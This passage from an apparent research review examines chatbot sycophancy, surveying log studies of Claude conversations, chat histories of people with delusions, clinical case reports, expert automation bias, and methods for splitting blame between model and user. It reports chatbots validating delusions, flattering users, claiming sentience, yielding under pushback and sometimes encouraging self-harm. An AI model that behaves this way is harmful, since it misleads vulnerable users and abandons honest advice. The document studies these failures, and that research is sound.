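Some of the increase did not depend on the particular user. Llama 4 Scout also became 15% more agreeable after an invented conversation, and Gemini 9%. A long conversation history may make some models more agreeable regardless of its content.

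Participants rated a different kind of sycophancy: how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. This increased only when the model could infer those views. Participants judged that GPT-4.1 Mini had an at least somewhat accurate idea of their politics in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. When the models guessed correctly, ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when they didn't.

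A model's sycophancy score therefore depends partly on who is using it. Most benchmarks present the model with a stranger, so they may underestimate how much it agrees with a regular user. GPT-5.1's results suggest that greater agreement with regular users isn't inevitable. The advice test measures only the model's replies, because nobody acted on them. Students at American colleges also may not be typical users.

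### Possible harm in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of this kind, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a person forming inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Since a transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened, they mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause it.

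One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A summary by Anthropic gives the rates in plain terms:

| Potential harm | What counts as severe | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 |
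| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the chatbot | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software, the most common subject.

Distorted beliefs come closest to the usual idea of sycophancy. They most often arose because the chatbot validated what the user already thought, with replies such as "CONFIRMED", and only rarely because it made something up. The other two categories mostly measure how much the user hands over to the chatbot. That can lead to a deference failure, but someone with poor judgement might do better by following good advice. The ratings don't show which of these happened because nobody checked whether the advice was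 right.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some described ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted. Some regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

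These figures are probably too low, because they include only people who returned to the same conversation and revealed what had happened. Someone who sent a cruel message and closed the app would not be counted. But nobody checked what users reported, and some of them might have sent an equally cruel message without the AI's help.

To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

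This is the pattern to expect if people mark down only the mistakes they notice. But the method partly accounts for the low ratings, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret. People who rate conversations are also unusual, and they rated the whole exchange rather than choosing between an agreeable reply and a franker one. The controlled experiments on user preference are better evidence on that choice.

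In the rated conversations, potential harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, whether people had become more willing to discuss personal problems, or whether different people were leaving ratings.

The classifications are uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The rates are better evidence of where problems are concentrated than of exactly how common they are.

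### When users push back

A later Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), looked directly for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found it in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality.

Conversations in which someone asked for guidance made up about 6% of the sample, so roughly one in 190 of all conversations was both a request for guidance and sycophantic. Sycophancy can look rare or common depending on whether researchers divide by all conversations or only by those where someone wanted advice.

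Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't, which fits the benchmarks in which models give way under pressure. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and 15% of others, so this pressure seems fairly common in real use. The difference in sycophancy rates doesn't prove that pushback caused the sycophancy, since people may push back more on questions where Claude is already inclined to agree with them. The rates also don't measure how often the user was right to object.

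The researchers also used the logs to test newer models. They took real conversations in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic, gave a newer model the first part as if it had written those replies itself, and graded what it wrote next. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. This kind of test has no live user, but it starts from a real person's conversation, so it could make model-only tests more realistic with little extra work.

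Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. Only 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, but others may have done so without mentioning it.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to check such findings. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. To protect users' privacy, the groups received only categories and percentages. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. One group, from Stanford, found that people usually adapted Claude's work instead of using it word for word, so the wholesale acceptance that worries Sharma, McCain and colleagues doesn't seem to be the norm.

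### Chat logs from people with delusions

Studies of millions of conversations usually treat each conversation separately, so they miss harm that builds up over months. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The histories averaged more than 20,000 messages each. Many participants came from a support group, and journalists referred others.

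A language model labelled every message. The chatbots attributed grand importance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. One participant died by suicide. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

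It is harder to say how unusual the chatbots' sycophancy was. Moore and colleagues report sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one passage and more than 80% in another. Their definition includes summarizing what the user has just said, though good listeners do this too. The chatbots did it in more than a third of their messages. The study also had no chat histories from heavy users who came to no harm, so we can't tell whether these chatbots were more sycophantic than usual or these users more vulnerable.

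*The Dynamics of Delusion* uses the order of messages in the same 19 histories as a partial substitute for a comparison arm. If a chatbot only echoed its user, its delusional messages wouldn't help predict the user's next message once the user's own earlier messages were taken into account, but they did. The user's immediate influence on the chatbot was stronger than the chatbot's on the user, but it faded faster, and after about two turns the chatbot's influence was larger.

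This is the real-world counterpart to the simulated delusional spirals, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. A developing manic episode could affect both what a user writes and how the chatbot replies. The labelling might also exaggerate the link, because the labelling model received each message along with the three before it. A delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was.

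### Case reports

Other evidence on delusions comes from journalists and doctors. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) cite a review of 20 cases from media reports and what they describe as the first published clinical case of new psychosis associated with a chatbot. These reports show what can happen but not how often, because the most dramatic cases are the most likely to be published.

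Case reports rarely isolate the chatbot's contribution. *You're Not Crazy* (2025) describes the first clinical case, in which the patient relapsed after returning to the chatbot but had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

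Researchers in Denmark searched the psychiatric hospital records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose notes suggested that a chatbot might have harmed them. Worsened delusions were the most common problem, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. These figures don't give a meaningful rate of harm, because doctors there don't routinely ask about chatbots, as PsyPost points out. The notes also can't show whether these patients would have got worse anyway.

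*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026) found 73 patients with psychosis whose records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center mentioned AI. Reviewers judged that 28 had "AI psychosis". Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded conversations with it, and 17 had used AI without apparent harm. Searching the records for the word "ChatGPT" alone would therefore have been a poor way to count cases.

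Among the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 17 were having their first psychotic episode, and in 18 the chatbot seemed mainly to have worsened an existing condition. Most of these cases appeared after GPT-4o was released in May 2024. This is only weak evidence against that model, because more than half of the study period came after its release and chatbot use was growing throughout.

Augustin and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be more than half a million people. The estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT made worse. People also had delusions about radio and television, which may have supplied the content of a delusion without causing the illness. Unlike radio and television, a chatbot can reply to a person and elaborate on what they say, but it is still unknown whether this creates new cases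 or mainly worsens existing ones.

Researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The histories and records would add information missing from the logs, such as patients' health before they used a chatbot and what happened to them afterwards. To estimate what the chatbot contributed, the researchers would also need data on similar patients who used one without getting worse or didn't use one.

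## How expertise, confidence and stakes change the harm

Most of the results so far are averages over everyone in an experiment. But if a chatbot wrongly agrees that two more tablets are safe, a pharmacist will probably notice and the flu patient may not. Experience seems to protect people from wrong AI advice, though far from completely. Weaker evidence suggests that regular chatbot users cope better with sycophancy. The evidence on confidence mostly concerns advice that wasn't sycophantic. None of the experiments with people described so far varied both the stakes of the same decision and how agreeable the chatbot was.

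### Knowing the subject

People who know a subject make fewer mistakes, so a sycophantic chatbot has fewer to repeat. The invented example of 100 questions shows roughly how much this could matter. The model again gets 80 right on its own, and users again follow good advice and resist bad advice three-quarters of the time. Only the user's own accuracy varies.

| User alone | With a model that keeps its answer | With a model that gives way half the time |
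|---|---|---|
| 40 | 74 | 57 |
| 60 | 81 | 70.5 |
| 90 | 91.5 | 90.8 |
| 95 | 93.3 | 94.1 |

The least expert user gains the most from the model and loses the most when it starts deferring to them. The most expert user does slightly better with a model that defers, because when they disagree with the model, it is usually wrong.

*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) makes a similar argument about real work. An expert's corrections are usually right, so a model that defers to them improves with each round, while a novice's corrections lead the same model further astray. The evidence is informal observation of 10 to 20 colleagues at a software company, which An treats as a source of hypotheses, not a test of them.

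The table gives this argument only limited support. The strongest user's score of 94.1 is still below the 95 they would get alone, so they would do best not to ask the model questions like these. Deference may be more useful to an expert who is drafting a contract or a program, since the model then does work the expert would otherwise have to do.

Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment can't show whether experts are safer, because all 24 students in it described themselves as non-experts. A short quiz did show that some students knew more than others. But Bo and colleagues tested only whether knowledge predicted more accurate final beliefs, regardless of which chatbot the student had used, and found no significant relationship (p = .35). They did not test whether the agreeing chatbot did less damage to students who knew more.

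There is some evidence that ability doesn't protect people from losing a right answer when they work with AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann found that the people who did worst alone gained the most from AI. The variance in people's ability was about 59% smaller when they worked with AI, partly because the best had little room to improve. But among people who had a right answer, the stronger problem-solvers were no less likely to lose it. This estimate, like their others of changed answers, comes from fitted equations.

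### Professionals who get wrong advice

Experiments on doctors test more directly whether experts can resist a bad answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest comparison between doctors with different levels of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a standard category for how suspicious it looked. For every mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product.

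| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the software's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still misread over half of the mammograms. A hospital that checked its radiologists' work only while the software was performing well would therefore see little benefit from experience.

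These figures may overstate the effect in practice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so we don't know how many of those 12 mammograms they would have read correctly on their own.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The study recorded the physicians' initial answers, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

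Physicians resisted wrong advice less often when they judged that a source supported it. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because a physician who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. But the difference suggests that expertise protects people less when a wrong answer appears to have evidence behind it.

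Training people to use AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan, every physician had completed a 20-hour course on AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the 44 physicians diagnosed six invented patients and could choose to consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice given to one group, which had significantly lower diagnostic scores than the group given advice without errors.

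The newsletter AI-Rx puts the difference at 14 percentage points and presents it as harm from using AI. But both groups could use AI, so the trial measures the harm from wrong advice compared with correct advice. It also can't show whether the course helped, because every participant took it.

Two other studies add little about the size of the effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not eliminate the harm. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that physicians' second attempts at a diagnosis often stayed the same or got worse after a model gave a biased answer. The odds ratio for this result has a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to over 5,800. An unchanged diagnosis may also mean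 the physician rightly ignored the answer.

None of these studies tested sycophancy, because the advice did not depend on what the doctor already thought. A radiologist may know enough to spot somebody else's mistake, but if a chatbot repeats the radiologist's own mistake, the gap in knowledge that caused it will also make the reply look right. The pathologists who followed an AI estimate more closely when it was near their own wrong one may be an example. Experts probably suffer less from sycophancy overall because they are wrong less often, but when they are wrong, they may be no safer than anyone else.

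### Using AI often and using it well

Experience with chatbots is different from knowledge of the subject. In the debugging experiment, the 22-point drop in the accuracy of students' beliefs applies to students who used chatbots less often. Bo and colleagues' estimates imply a drop of only about 4 points for frequent users.

This result is fragile. Fifteen of the 24 students used chatbots every day, so there were at most nine less frequent users, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 34 points. The analysis also had no separate term for chatbot use, so if frequent users simply learned more from both chatbots, some of that advantage would look like protection from sycophancy. Frequent users were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, so any protection they had probably didn't come from recognizing it.

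Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment, which was much larger, points in the same direction. The baseline model produced more convergence among people who used AI at least once a week (p = 0.02). The researchers suggest that regular users have learned how much chatbots favour the user's side and allow for it.

But regular users might instead trust chatbots more. In the earlier example of slanted investment advice, two people ended up 30 points apart if they didn't expect the slant and 20 if they did. If they didn't expect it but gave the advice three-quarters of the weight instead of half, they would end up 25 points apart. So either more scepticism or more trust would produce the extra convergence. Regular users rated the conversations as considerably more useful, which fits greater trust at least as well as greater scepticism.

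People can also use AI often without being good at it. Riedl and Weidmann found that people's solo ability mattered roughly half as much when they had AI to help them. Skill at working with AI mattered more on questions that the AI tended to get right, which suggests that part of the skill is getting a good answer out of a capable model.

This skill doesn't seem to be just a matter of practice. When a person's message showed more awareness than was usual for them of what the AI did and didn't know, the AI's reply tended to be better. A person's experience with chatbots hardly changes from one question to the next, so it can't easily explain the better replies.

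### Stated confidence and felt confidence

Confidence can affect the harm at two points. How confident a user says they are may change how readily the model gives way, and how confident they feel may change whether they check the reply.

*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) was an early test of whether a user's stated confidence changes the harm. Five open models answered factual and reasoning questions or predicted how conversations would end, with wrong suggestions from an invented user who claimed to be either 80% or 20% sure. Hesitant suggestions reduced accuracy almost as much as confident ones, with a difference of less than 3 percentage points in every comparison. On the prediction task, Qwen2 72B lost 20.2 points with a confident user and 17.4 with a hesitant one. The smaller Mistral 7B lost very slightly more with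 the hesitant user.

The models used the confidence figures poorly. If a negotiation can end only in a deal or no deal, somebody who is 20% sure of a deal is in effect predicting no deal. A model that used this information properly would have moved away from the suggestion. All five models are now obsolete, and current ones may respond to hesitation more sensibly, but the test would be easy to repeat.

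Users had little chance of noticing this influence, because only 1.5% of the explanations Sicilia and colleagues examined mentioned that the user's suggestion had affected the answer. A flu patient who writes "I'm pretty sure it's fine" therefore can't rely on the reply to show how much that remark affected the answer.

The best-known evidence on felt confidence comes from people who misjudge their own ability. In a study by He and colleagues, 249 people answered logic questions, saw an AI's answer, and decided whether to change theirs. The AI was right two-thirds of the time and did not adjust its answers to the user's view. After six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right, and the researchers grouped them by how accurate their estimates were.

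| | Overestimated their score | Judged it correctly | Underestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 45% | 61% | 72% |
| Followed the AI when it was right and they were wrong (RAIR) | 27% | 58% | 65% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong (RSR) | 27% | 41% | 67% |

People who overestimated themselves were less likely to accept a correction. They were also the least likely to keep a right answer, so stubbornness alone doesn't explain their behavior.

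However, the groups and the results come from the same six questions. Somebody who switched the wrong way on a few of them got a lower score, which made them more likely to be classed as overestimating their score. Some of the relationship between overconfidence and poor use of advice therefore comes from the method itself.

A second part of the experiment has a similar weakness. Some participants completed a tutorial that showed them their mistakes, then answered six more questions. Those who had overestimated themselves then seemed to use advice better, while the accuracy of those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the second group feel superior to the AI. But people who do unusually well on one short test tend to do worse on the next, and people who do unusually badly tend to improve, so both groups might have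 changed without any tutorial. Overall, participants who had the tutorial did no better on the later questions than those who didn't.

If the differences in the table are at least partly real, sycophancy may harm overconfident people less per mistake. Suppose the user is wrong and the model is right on 100 questions. People who overestimated themselves would accept 27 corrections, and people who judged themselves correctly would accept 58. A model that gives way half the time withholds half of these corrections, so the first group would miss out on 13.5 right answers and the second group 29. Overconfident people could still lose more in total if they make many more mistakes. Even then, a firmer chatbot would give them limited help, because they would ignore many of its corrections.

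Making people less confident does not necessarily make them check more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) randomly assigned 192 people to see AI answers to difficult medical questions with different displays of the AI's uncertainty, or with none. Half of the answers were wrong. Showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but they also searched the web and opened the sources less often. They seem to have used the display as a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

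The answers in that experiment were also the same for everyone, so it does not show how uncertain people respond to a chatbot that agrees with them. Since agreement raises confidence, as it did in the self-diagnosis experiment, researchers need to measure users' confidence before the conversation. A later measurement would include the chatbot's effect.

### Three kinds of stakes

Researchers can raise the stakes of a decision by paying people more for a right answer, or by making a mistake more harmful or harder to undo. Each change may affect people differently, so a result found with one may not hold for the others.

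Payment is the easiest stake to vary, but paying participants doesn't in itself test the effect of payment. He et al. gave everyone £0.10 for each correct decision. Conlon and Schwardmann paid for performance in most of their tasks, often with a $3 bonus. Some of their other tasks were hypothetical, but these involved different decisions, so comparing them with the paid tasks would not isolate the effect of money. The baseline model's effect did not differ significantly between financial and other tasks, or between moral and other tasks, but neither comparison shows what would happen if the same decision mattered more.

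Severity is harder to study because researchers can't put participants in real danger. They can write two versions of the same medicine question, one with a stomach ache as the possible result and the other with liver failure. That would show whether people take more care when an imagined danger is more severe, but they may behave differently when they are ill, tired and want their headache to stop.

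Some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. Someone who puts their savings in the wrong account can usually move them, while someone who resigns may not get the job back. But people have to notice a mistake before they can reverse it, and even a reversible mistake can be harmful if it goes unnoticed for years. Sycophancy could make people slower to notice if they ask the same chatbot whether their decision is working out.

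Higher stakes might also make people more careful. An suggests that systems should make it harder to accept advice quickly when a decision is important, but did not test this. But if a mistake does 20 times as much harm, people would have to become 95% less likely to act on it for the expected harm to stay the same.

### Weighing errors by their cost

The expected harm from a model giving way to a mistaken user is the product of four terms:

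Expected harm = chance that the user is wrong × chance that the model then gives way × chance that the user then acts on the reply × cost of the mistake

Suppose 20% of people who ask about the flu medicine wrongly think that the extra tablets are safe. The model defers to half of them, and 60% of those people take the tablets. If taking them causes an average harm of 50 on some scale, the expected harm per person who asks is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 50 = 3.

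Some of these people would have taken the tablets even after a warning. If 40% would have, the model's deference raises the chance of acting by only 20 percentage points. The harm it adds is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 50 = 1, a third of the total. To estimate the added harm, researchers need a comparison arm in which the model gives the warning.

Subject knowledge mainly lowers the first term. Stated confidence could affect the second, felt confidence the third, and stakes both the third and the fourth. Because the terms can depend on one another, multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all sycophantic replies concern small matters, where people act on 90% of them and each mistake causes 1 unit of harm. The other half concern serious matters, where people act on 10% and each mistake causes 20 units. Multiplying the average chance of acting (50%) by the average harm of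 a mistake (10.5) gives an expected harm of 5.25 per reply. The correct figure is 1.45, because people act less often when a mistake would do more harm. Researchers should therefore calculate the harm for each kind of question separately and then combine the results.

Weighting errors by cost can also reverse the ranking of two chatbots:

| | Harmful errors in 1,000 conversations | Cost of each error | Total cost |
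|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Chatbot B | 2 | 20 | 40 |

Chatbot A makes five times as many errors as Chatbot B, but Chatbot B does four times as much harm. Chatbot A would do more harm if we assumed that each of Chatbot B's errors was less than five times as harmful as one of Chatbot A's. Since people will disagree about how bad an error is, researchers should publish the number of errors of each kind so that readers can apply their own weights.

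Rare errors also make the total harm uncertain. Chatbot B made only two errors, so the 95% confidence interval for its total harm runs from about 5 to 144, compared with about 5 to 18 for Chatbot A. The test is too small to show which is worse. If the error rates stayed the same over 10,000 conversations, the intervals would no longer overlap. Counting errors takes less data, but the number of errors matters less than the total harm.

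### Testing the three factors together

LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment under way at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that records people's starting confidence and separately varies how far a chatbot shifts its answer towards the user's view and how flattering it sounds. The researchers suggest that people with less confidence or expertise may benefit from leaning more on a sycophantic chatbot. That could be true of encouragement, but it seems less likely for the content of the answers, since people who know less have more mistakes for the chatbot to repeat. LaMontagne reports no results yet and does not mention varying the stakes.

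To test expertise, confidence and stakes together, a study would need:

- people with a wide range of subject knowledge, which the researchers measure with a test beforehand, along with separate measures of how often they use AI and how well they work with it
- each person's initial answer and confidence, and the model's independent answer to the same question
- random assignment to a model that gives way, a model that keeps its independent answer, or no AI
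- opening messages that state the same view with high or low confidence, also assigned at random
- random variation in the stakes of the same question, with separate versions for payment, severity and whether people can change their answer later
- a record of what people check before they give their final answer.

Testing how expertise and stakes change the harm takes many participants. By a rough calculation, a study needs about 800 people, each answering one question, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in error rates between an agreeable model and a firm one. It needs about 3,100 to detect whether that difference is 10 points larger for novices than for experts, and about 12,500 to detect whether high stakes change this gap between novices and experts by another 10 points. Asking each person several questions would reduce these numbers, but an experiment with a few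 hundred participants could easily miss even a large interaction.

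## How to divide an error between the model and the person

When a chatbot wrongly agrees with the flu patient and the patient takes the tablets, people may want to know whose mistake it was. They could be asking what caused the error, what change would most easily prevent others like it, or who is to blame, and these questions can have different answers.

Both sides caused the error, because the patient would have been safe if either the model had given its independent answer or the patient had read the label. The easiest way to prevent such errors might be to train the model to state the daily limit whenever someone mentions acetaminophen, even if the patient was more careless. Blame depends on what each side should have done. A feverish patient who trusts a confident reply at two in the morning may deserve very little blame, and it may make more sense to blame the company that trained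 the model than the model.

### Replacing one side at a time

Researchers can measure how much the model and the user each add to a pair's errors by replacing one side's behaviour with a reference standard, the behaviour they think it should have shown, and measuring the error rate again. The model's standard could be its independent answer, and the user's could be checking the reply before acting on it.

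Suppose researchers test two models and two kinds of user on the same questions and find these error rates:

| | User checks the reply | User accepts the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent model** | 10% | 20% |
| **Agreeing model** | 18% | 40% |

The pair's error rate is 40% when both the model and the user fail and 10% when neither does, a difference of 30 points. If the researchers replace the model first, the rate falls to 20%, so the model seems to account for 20 of the 30 points. If they replace the user first, the rate falls to 18%, and replacing the model then removes only 8 more points.

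The order matters because each failure makes the other worse. The model's agreement alone adds 8 points to the error rate and the user's acceptance alone adds 10, for a total of 18. The other 12 points appear only when both fail. Fixing either side removes all 12, so we can't tell from the error rates which side those points belong to.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, deals with this by averaging over every possible order:

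Model's share = (8 + 20) ÷ 2 = 14 points

User's share = (10 + 22) ÷ 2 = 16 points

Each side gets the points it adds alone, plus half of the 12.

There is an argument for splitting the 12 points evenly, as the Shapley value does. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that only the Shapley value has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the total, agents who contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on how much difference it makes and never falls when that difference grows.

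A simpler method is to blame each side for the errors that fixing it alone would prevent. In the example, this assigns 20 points to the model and 22 to the user, a total of 42 when there are only 30 to divide. The method can also assign too little blame. If either failure were enough by itself to push errors to 40%, fixing only one side would prevent no errors, so neither side would get any blame.

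The Shapley value has a different weakness, which could affect people who have learned to distrust chatbots. Triantafyllou and colleagues replace each agent's behaviour with whatever would work best given what the others are doing. Suppose users can either follow a model or ignore it, with these error rates:

| | User follows the model | User ignores the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent model** | 10% | 30% |
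| **Agreeing model** | 40% | 30% |

A user does better by ignoring the agreeing model than by following it, but the Shapley value assigns the user 10 points of blame for ignoring it and only 5 for following it. Ignoring the model would be a 20-point mistake if the model were independent, and half of that counts against the user. Following the agreeing model is a 10-point mistake that disappears once the model improves, so the user gets half of 10. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a method will sometimes increase an agent's blame for doing better if it divides the whole total, treats equal contributors equally, and gives no blame to agents who make no difference.

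The shares also don't show which side to fix. Suppose a million users each ask a company's agreeing model one question and accept its answer. Retraining the model costs $1 million and prevents 200,000 errors, or $5 per error. A reminder to check costs $220,000 but persuades only one user in ten, so it prevents 22,000 errors at $10 each. Retraining is cheaper per error even though the user has the larger Shapley share. After retraining, the same reminder prevents only 10,000 errors, at $22 each.

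### Choosing the reference standard

Researchers must decide what to replace each side with before they can use any of these formulas. In the four-condition example, they might decide it is unreasonable to expect ordinary people to check every reply. Accepting the reply then becomes the standard for users, so only the model has failed. Someone else might argue that users should know that all chatbots are somewhat agreeable.

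| Standard for the model | Standard for the user | Extra errors | Model's share | User's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Checks | 30 | 14 | 16 |
| Independent | Accepts | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Agreeing | Checks | 22 | 0 | 22 |

Every row uses the same data, and the pair's error rate is 40% in each. Only the standards differ, yet the model is responsible for all of the error in one row and none of it in another.

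A standard can also depend on what each side is capable of. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and don't brake, so they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop. For the second, the chance would have been 60%. Mu and Najib compare what each car did with the best it could have done to prevent a crash:

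First car's share = ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Second car's share = ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88 because there was a 12% chance of a crash even if both cars had braked, and neither car is responsible for that part. The first car is more responsible because it had a better chance of stopping. By the same reasoning, a pharmacist who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer about acetaminophen is more responsible than a patient who accepts it, and a model that can produce the right answer is more responsible for deferring than one that can't.

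When assigning blame, judging users by what they are able to do seems fairer than judging them against perfection. Guo and colleagues' reliance loss and discrimination loss compare users with a perfectly rational decision-maker, but nobody deserves blame merely for being less than perfectly rational.

### When one side changes the other

A chatbot's reply can affect whether people check it, but the four-condition example leaves this out by treating checking as a fixed habit of the user. Suppose 60% of users check the independent model's replies and only 30% check the agreeing model's, because agreement makes users more confident. With the error rates from the first table, the independent model leads to errors on 14% of questions and the agreeing model on 33.4%, a difference of 19.4 points. If 60% of users had checked the agreeing model's replies too, its error rate would have been 26.8%.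 So 6.6 of the 19.4 points come from the model making people less careful. Researchers who blamed users for every unchecked reply would wrongly attribute those 6.6 points to the users.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates effects like these over a longer series of decisions. In one simulation, a clinician and an AI treat a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at one step, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. About 46% of the override's effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest comes from the change in the patient's condition.

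A conversation with a chatbot has a similar structure, since a different first reply would change what the user writes next and how the model responds. But to calculate these percentages, the researchers needed assumptions about how chance events would have turned out and a complete model of the patient, the clinician and the AI, and nobody has such a model of a person asking for advice.

An experiment with several versions of the chatbot is more practical. Researchers can randomly assign people to an agreeable or an independent model. They can't make people check carefully, but they can make checking easier for half of them, for instance by showing the medicine's label beside the conversation. This would measure how many errors easier checking prevents, which may be more useful to a developer than knowing how a perfectly careful user would have done.

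### A framework for cases that an AI passes to a person

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a framework for systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They define blameworthiness as the increase in the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative, usually one in which people decide every case. If doctors alone would misread 10% of X-rays and the combined system misreads 14%, its blameworthiness is 4 percentage points. If the system makes fewer errors than doctors alone, its blameworthiness is zero. The framework can also discount blameworthiness for savings in time or money, so a discount factor of 0.75 would reduce the 4 points to 3.

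To assign responsibility for an error, Qi and colleagues ask whether people working alone would also have made it. They call the error inevitable if so and avoidable if not.

| Error | Did the AI flag the case? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable | Yes | The person who decided |

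Qi and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, using a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one in place of a doctor. The system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and the AI had flagged only two of the inevitable cases. Under their method, the AI and its designers are therefore responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, although flagging would have made no difference to 83 of them. They defend this by arguing that a responsible AI should always consider whether asking a person might help. That is a reasonable standard for blame, but it means the categories don't measure what caused an error.

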